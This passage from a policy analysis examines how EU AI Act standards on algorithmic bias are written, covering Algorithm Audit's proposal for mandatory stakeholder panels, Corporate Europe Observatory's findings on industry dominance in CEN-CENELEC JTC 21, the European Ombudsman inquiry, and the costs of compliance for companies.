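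On participation, the draft that NEN put out for consultation in March 2026 came closer to Algorithm Audit's proposal than the bill does. According to the state commission, the draft required public bodies to discuss with the people affected whether profiling was desirable and necessary, and to reach a provisional decision in close consultation with them. An independent audit had to follow before the final decision. Still, people have less influence when they talk with the organisation that wants the algorithm than when they sit on an independent commission that publishes its advice.

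### Where measurement stops

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) commissioned Weerts's study. The Institute's summary, *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen*, concludes that quantitative methods alone can neither prove nor prevent discrimination. A difference between groups may be objectively justified, so it does not prove discrimination. Prevention fails when developers correct the difference without knowing its cause.

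Weerts gives the example of an American algorithm that allocated extra medical care by predicting patients' future costs as a stand-in for their needs. Hospitals and insurers spent less on patients of colour, so these patients received lower risk scores than white patients who were equally ill. The developers could have equalised selection rates with a lower threshold for patients of colour, but the scores would still have measured costs instead of needs. Predicting chronic conditions instead made the scores less skewed. A separate threshold for each ethnic group would also make ethnicity an explicit criterion, which the law in the Netherlands allows only in exceptional cases.

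People who do this work seem to want more help with the judgment than with the statistics. Weerts's interviewees described weighing proportionality as one of their greatest challenges, and several said that the choice should not be theirs. They would like to learn from other organisations, but most cases are handled privately. Algoprudence would meet that need. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens recommends that a team with at least a lawyer, a data scientist and an expert in the field carry out the analysis. Algorithm Audit would also include people the algorithm might select.

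## Criticism from civil society, scholars and industry

The main complaint about the committees that write the European standards is also about who gets a say. Critics add that standards bodies should not interpret fundamental rights, and that companies need clearer and cheaper rules than the process has produced so far. Most were writing about the whole system, but their arguments are also relevant to Algorithm Audit's proposal for mandatory panels.

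### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, compiled its own. The group searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles. Its *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, counts 143 people.

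| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies account for 55% of the listed members. The researchers relied on what people said about themselves and could not confirm every membership. They saw no reason to suspect a bias, but consultants, unlike civil servants, have a commercial motive to advertise committee work. The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the membership at more than 200. If the total were exactly 200, the share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 57 missing people worked for corporations or consultancies, to 68%, if all of them did.

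In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, the European Commission did not contest the main finding. It acknowledged that industry still supplied most participants and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that far more societal organisations and fundamental rights experts were taking part than in work on standards for other product safety laws, citing ANEC, ETUC, the children's rights group 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit.

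The European Commission gave a different picture in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. The Commission did not explain how the questionnaire classed consultants, but if it treated them as independents, 62% of members would be outside the corporations by Corporate Europe Observatory's own figures. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office, and consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent. Whether industry has a majority may therefore depend on whom the consultants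 represent, which outsiders cannot check.

Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. She wrote in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "broader discretionary choices" about safety and rights as well as technical ones.

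The Commission resisted most of these demands. Corporate Europe Observatory had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. It also said that it held no record of the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. On the minutes, it argued that the Court of Justice's ruling on public access did not extend to preparatory documents. Anjinho replied in a letter of April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had taken no position on preparatory documents.

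The European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission in a decision of 25 November 2026 (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho still encouraged it to use its existing means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The decision did not find that the committee is balanced. The Ombudsman could examine CEN and CENELEC only through the Commission's supervision because they are private bodies.

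Algorithm Audit's presence is a weak part of the Commission's answer to the complaint. National bodies cast the votes, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted 30 industry members among the 52 on the Dutch AI committee. More Philips branches than civil society organisations sat on that committee. A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has a branch, while Algorithm Audit has only one national committee in which to make its case. One expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

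Differences in EU funding widen the gap. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for their standards work on all subjects. Both are among four organisations with a legal right to such support, which Algorithm Audit lacks.

One well-prepared expert can still matter in a small committee. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the text. Members of JTC 21 also challenged the international standards' definition of risk, which would have let a company weigh people's rights against its own profit. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and the international committee said nobody had objected to the definition at international level.

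Securing a mandatory panel would be harder than challenging the international definition, which the Commission agreed did not fit the AI Act. The Act does not mention panels, and the companies helping to write the standards would have to pay for them.

### Whether standards should deal with rights at all

In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue that nobody can certify compliance with fundamental rights against a technical standard, because violations depend too much on context and a judge has to determine them. This objection would apply even if the committee writing the standard were perfectly balanced.

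For facial recognition, the American standards institute NIST has compared several ways of summarising how error rates differ between groups. One is the average across groups, but a system with an error rate of 1% for four groups and 6% for a fifth has the same 2% average as a system with 2% for all five. Comparing the best and worst groups would expose the gap, but Gornet and Maxwell note that such measures are unstable, because a slight change in parameters can produce a completely different result. Choosing either measure for a standard affects which groups' problems become visible, even though it looks like a statistical decision.

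Gornet and Maxwell argue that a standard can define fairness measures and how to calculate them, but should not choose the right measure for a given use, set a pass mark, or decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. They would leave these decisions to regulators and judges. Pass marks are normal in product safety, where a standard may specify how long a material must resist fire. But a pass mark for discrimination would amount to an accepted level of discrimination, and a company that reached it could call its system "fair enough" and stop improving it.

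Civil society groups had made a similar case while the Act was still a draft. In *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, the digital rights network EDRi, ANEC and the European Disability Forum proposed limiting harmonised standards to technical performance, documentation and processes. They would have let standards cover procedural matters where needed to interpret the Act, but not the interpretation of fundamental rights. They cited Article 10(2)(f), the provision on bias, as an example of where the draft risked exceeding these limits.

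Lawmakers kept bias within the scope of the standards, but they also adopted a measure that the three groups considered an essential counterpart. For many of the uses in Annex III, the final Act requires the organisation using the system to assess its effects on fundamental rights.

The Commission argues in its defence that it has the last word, and that member states or the European Parliament can formally object after it cites a standard. This safeguard is limited because the Commission also decides what to do about an objection. Davis and Schmidt offer the more practical defence that leaving details to standards keeps the law general enough to survive changes in technology and gives companies legal certainty. They share many of the critics' doubts, but point out that criticising the lawmakers' choice is easier than finding a solution within the EU's chosen framework.

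Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" when standards are late or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. A system that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows harmonised standards. Yeung and Shaw propose that the Commission use this power for contested subjects. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, has also suggested common specifications for rights concerns that the standards miss. It also proposes a benchmarking institute to take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately.

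A common specification written by the Commission would address much of the complaint about who decides. A public institution would be accountable for the text, and companies would no longer help draft it, though they could presumably still lobby. It would do less to answer the objection that no general rule can settle what is fair, and Algorithm Audit's argument is of this kind. If a fairness threshold is wrong in a standard because the right answer varies from case to case, it is just as wrong in a common specification. The Commission could, however, use a common specification to require that a panel be convened, and industry would have no vote on that requirement in JTC 21.

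In February 2026 the European Commission said that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage", but that it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delays. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

Parie chose to work inside the committees, but he is closer to the critics than that suggests. ANEC, which co-wrote the paper on limiting standards, now has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. The three groups could probably accept a panel requirement as procedural, since the standard would specify whom to consult and leave the interpretation of rights to others. Gornet and Maxwell themselves accept that standards can describe a company's ethics board and the kinds of decisions it can make. But their argument would count against treating a panel's approval as proof that a system respects fundamental rights.

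Another drawback of working inside the process is that it helps the Commission defend the process as inclusive. The Commission named Algorithm Audit in making that defence to Corporate Europe Observatory in 2025 and to the Ombudsman in 2026. Algorithm Audit's participation will have supported the defence even if JTC 21 rejects panels. Outside critics avoid this problem, but they give up early access to the drafts.

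### What companies need from a standard

Companies have different complaints. A 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, based on interviews with 23 organisations, raised concerns about the cost of compliance, the time available and the burden on small firms. The burden is uneven because much of the work, such as reading the standards, writing the documentation and running the tests, is the same however many customers a system has.

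The Digital Omnibus has since given providers more time, but it has not made a standard cheaper to follow. Large companies also bear some responsibility for the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Big Tech made what one expert called a "big push" to reuse ISO/IEC 42001, and that a dispute over whether to do so delayed the quality management standard by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that such delays were deliberate. The dispute also hurt small firms that were waiting for a text to work from.

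In October 2026 the Commission proposed to speed up standard-setting. Faster work would help companies that have to plan products around the deadlines, but it could make participation harder for small organisations if it shortens the time for comments. A source at one non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the committee's documents had taken nine months.

Certainty also requires precision. A company cannot plan for a requirement that two inspectors would read differently, and an authority will struggle to enforce it. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer standards that focus on best practice over enforceable requirements. But only requirements help to give a provider the presumption of conformity, so companies that want looser text would get less protection from it.

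The Commission reviews standards against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. In February 2025, it used the checklist in an interim review of all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, among other things. Three of the criteria are difficult for a mandatory panel.

| Criterion | Could a panel requirement meet it? |
|---|---|
| The wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices | Yes, if the standard specifies who must sit on the panel and what they must see |
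| Tests are reproducible and objectively verifiable | Yes for the panel's composition, records and reasons, but not for the quality of its advice |
| Requirements apply to the product, not to the company's competence or resources | Doubtful, because convening a panel is something a company does |

A rule to "consult relevant stakeholders" would fail the first criterion. A stricter version could require at least two panel members from the groups the system affects, and bar anyone with a financial interest in the provider. The provider would have to keep a file with the selection criteria and measured disparities the panel saw, the panel's written advice, any dissents and the provider's answer to each recommendation. Two inspectors reading the same file should agree on whether it is complete.

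The third criterion is the hardest to meet, but EN 18286 is a precedent because it also covers what a provider does. That standard was easier to justify, since Article 17 is itself about quality management. Supporters of panels could answer that Article 10 also regulates what providers do, by requiring appropriate data management practices. They could also present the panel's advice as part of the system's bias assessment, so that the requirement would apply to the product's documentation.

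A system can have complete documentation and still be unfair. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can tick all the boxes "and then the harm may still be there". A panel could have the right members but receive the figures only a day before it meets. Most providers of high-risk systems will also carry out their own conformity assessment, so their own staff would usually be the first to check the documentation.

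The cost would depend mainly on how often a provider needs a panel. If five members each spent three days on a case at €500 a day, the panel would cost €7,500, not counting the work of preparing the file. A start-up with one product could probably afford this once, but a separate panel for each of 20 customers who used the system differently would cost it €150,000.

A provider also cannot predict what a panel of five people will conclude, whereas it can run a statistical test before launch and know whether it has passed. The standard could reduce that uncertainty by requiring the provider only to respond to the panel's advice in writing, much as NTA 8047 requires a public body to justify a deviation or revise its approach. Inspectors could easily check this, but a company could then reject every recommendation and still comply, as long as its responses were complete.
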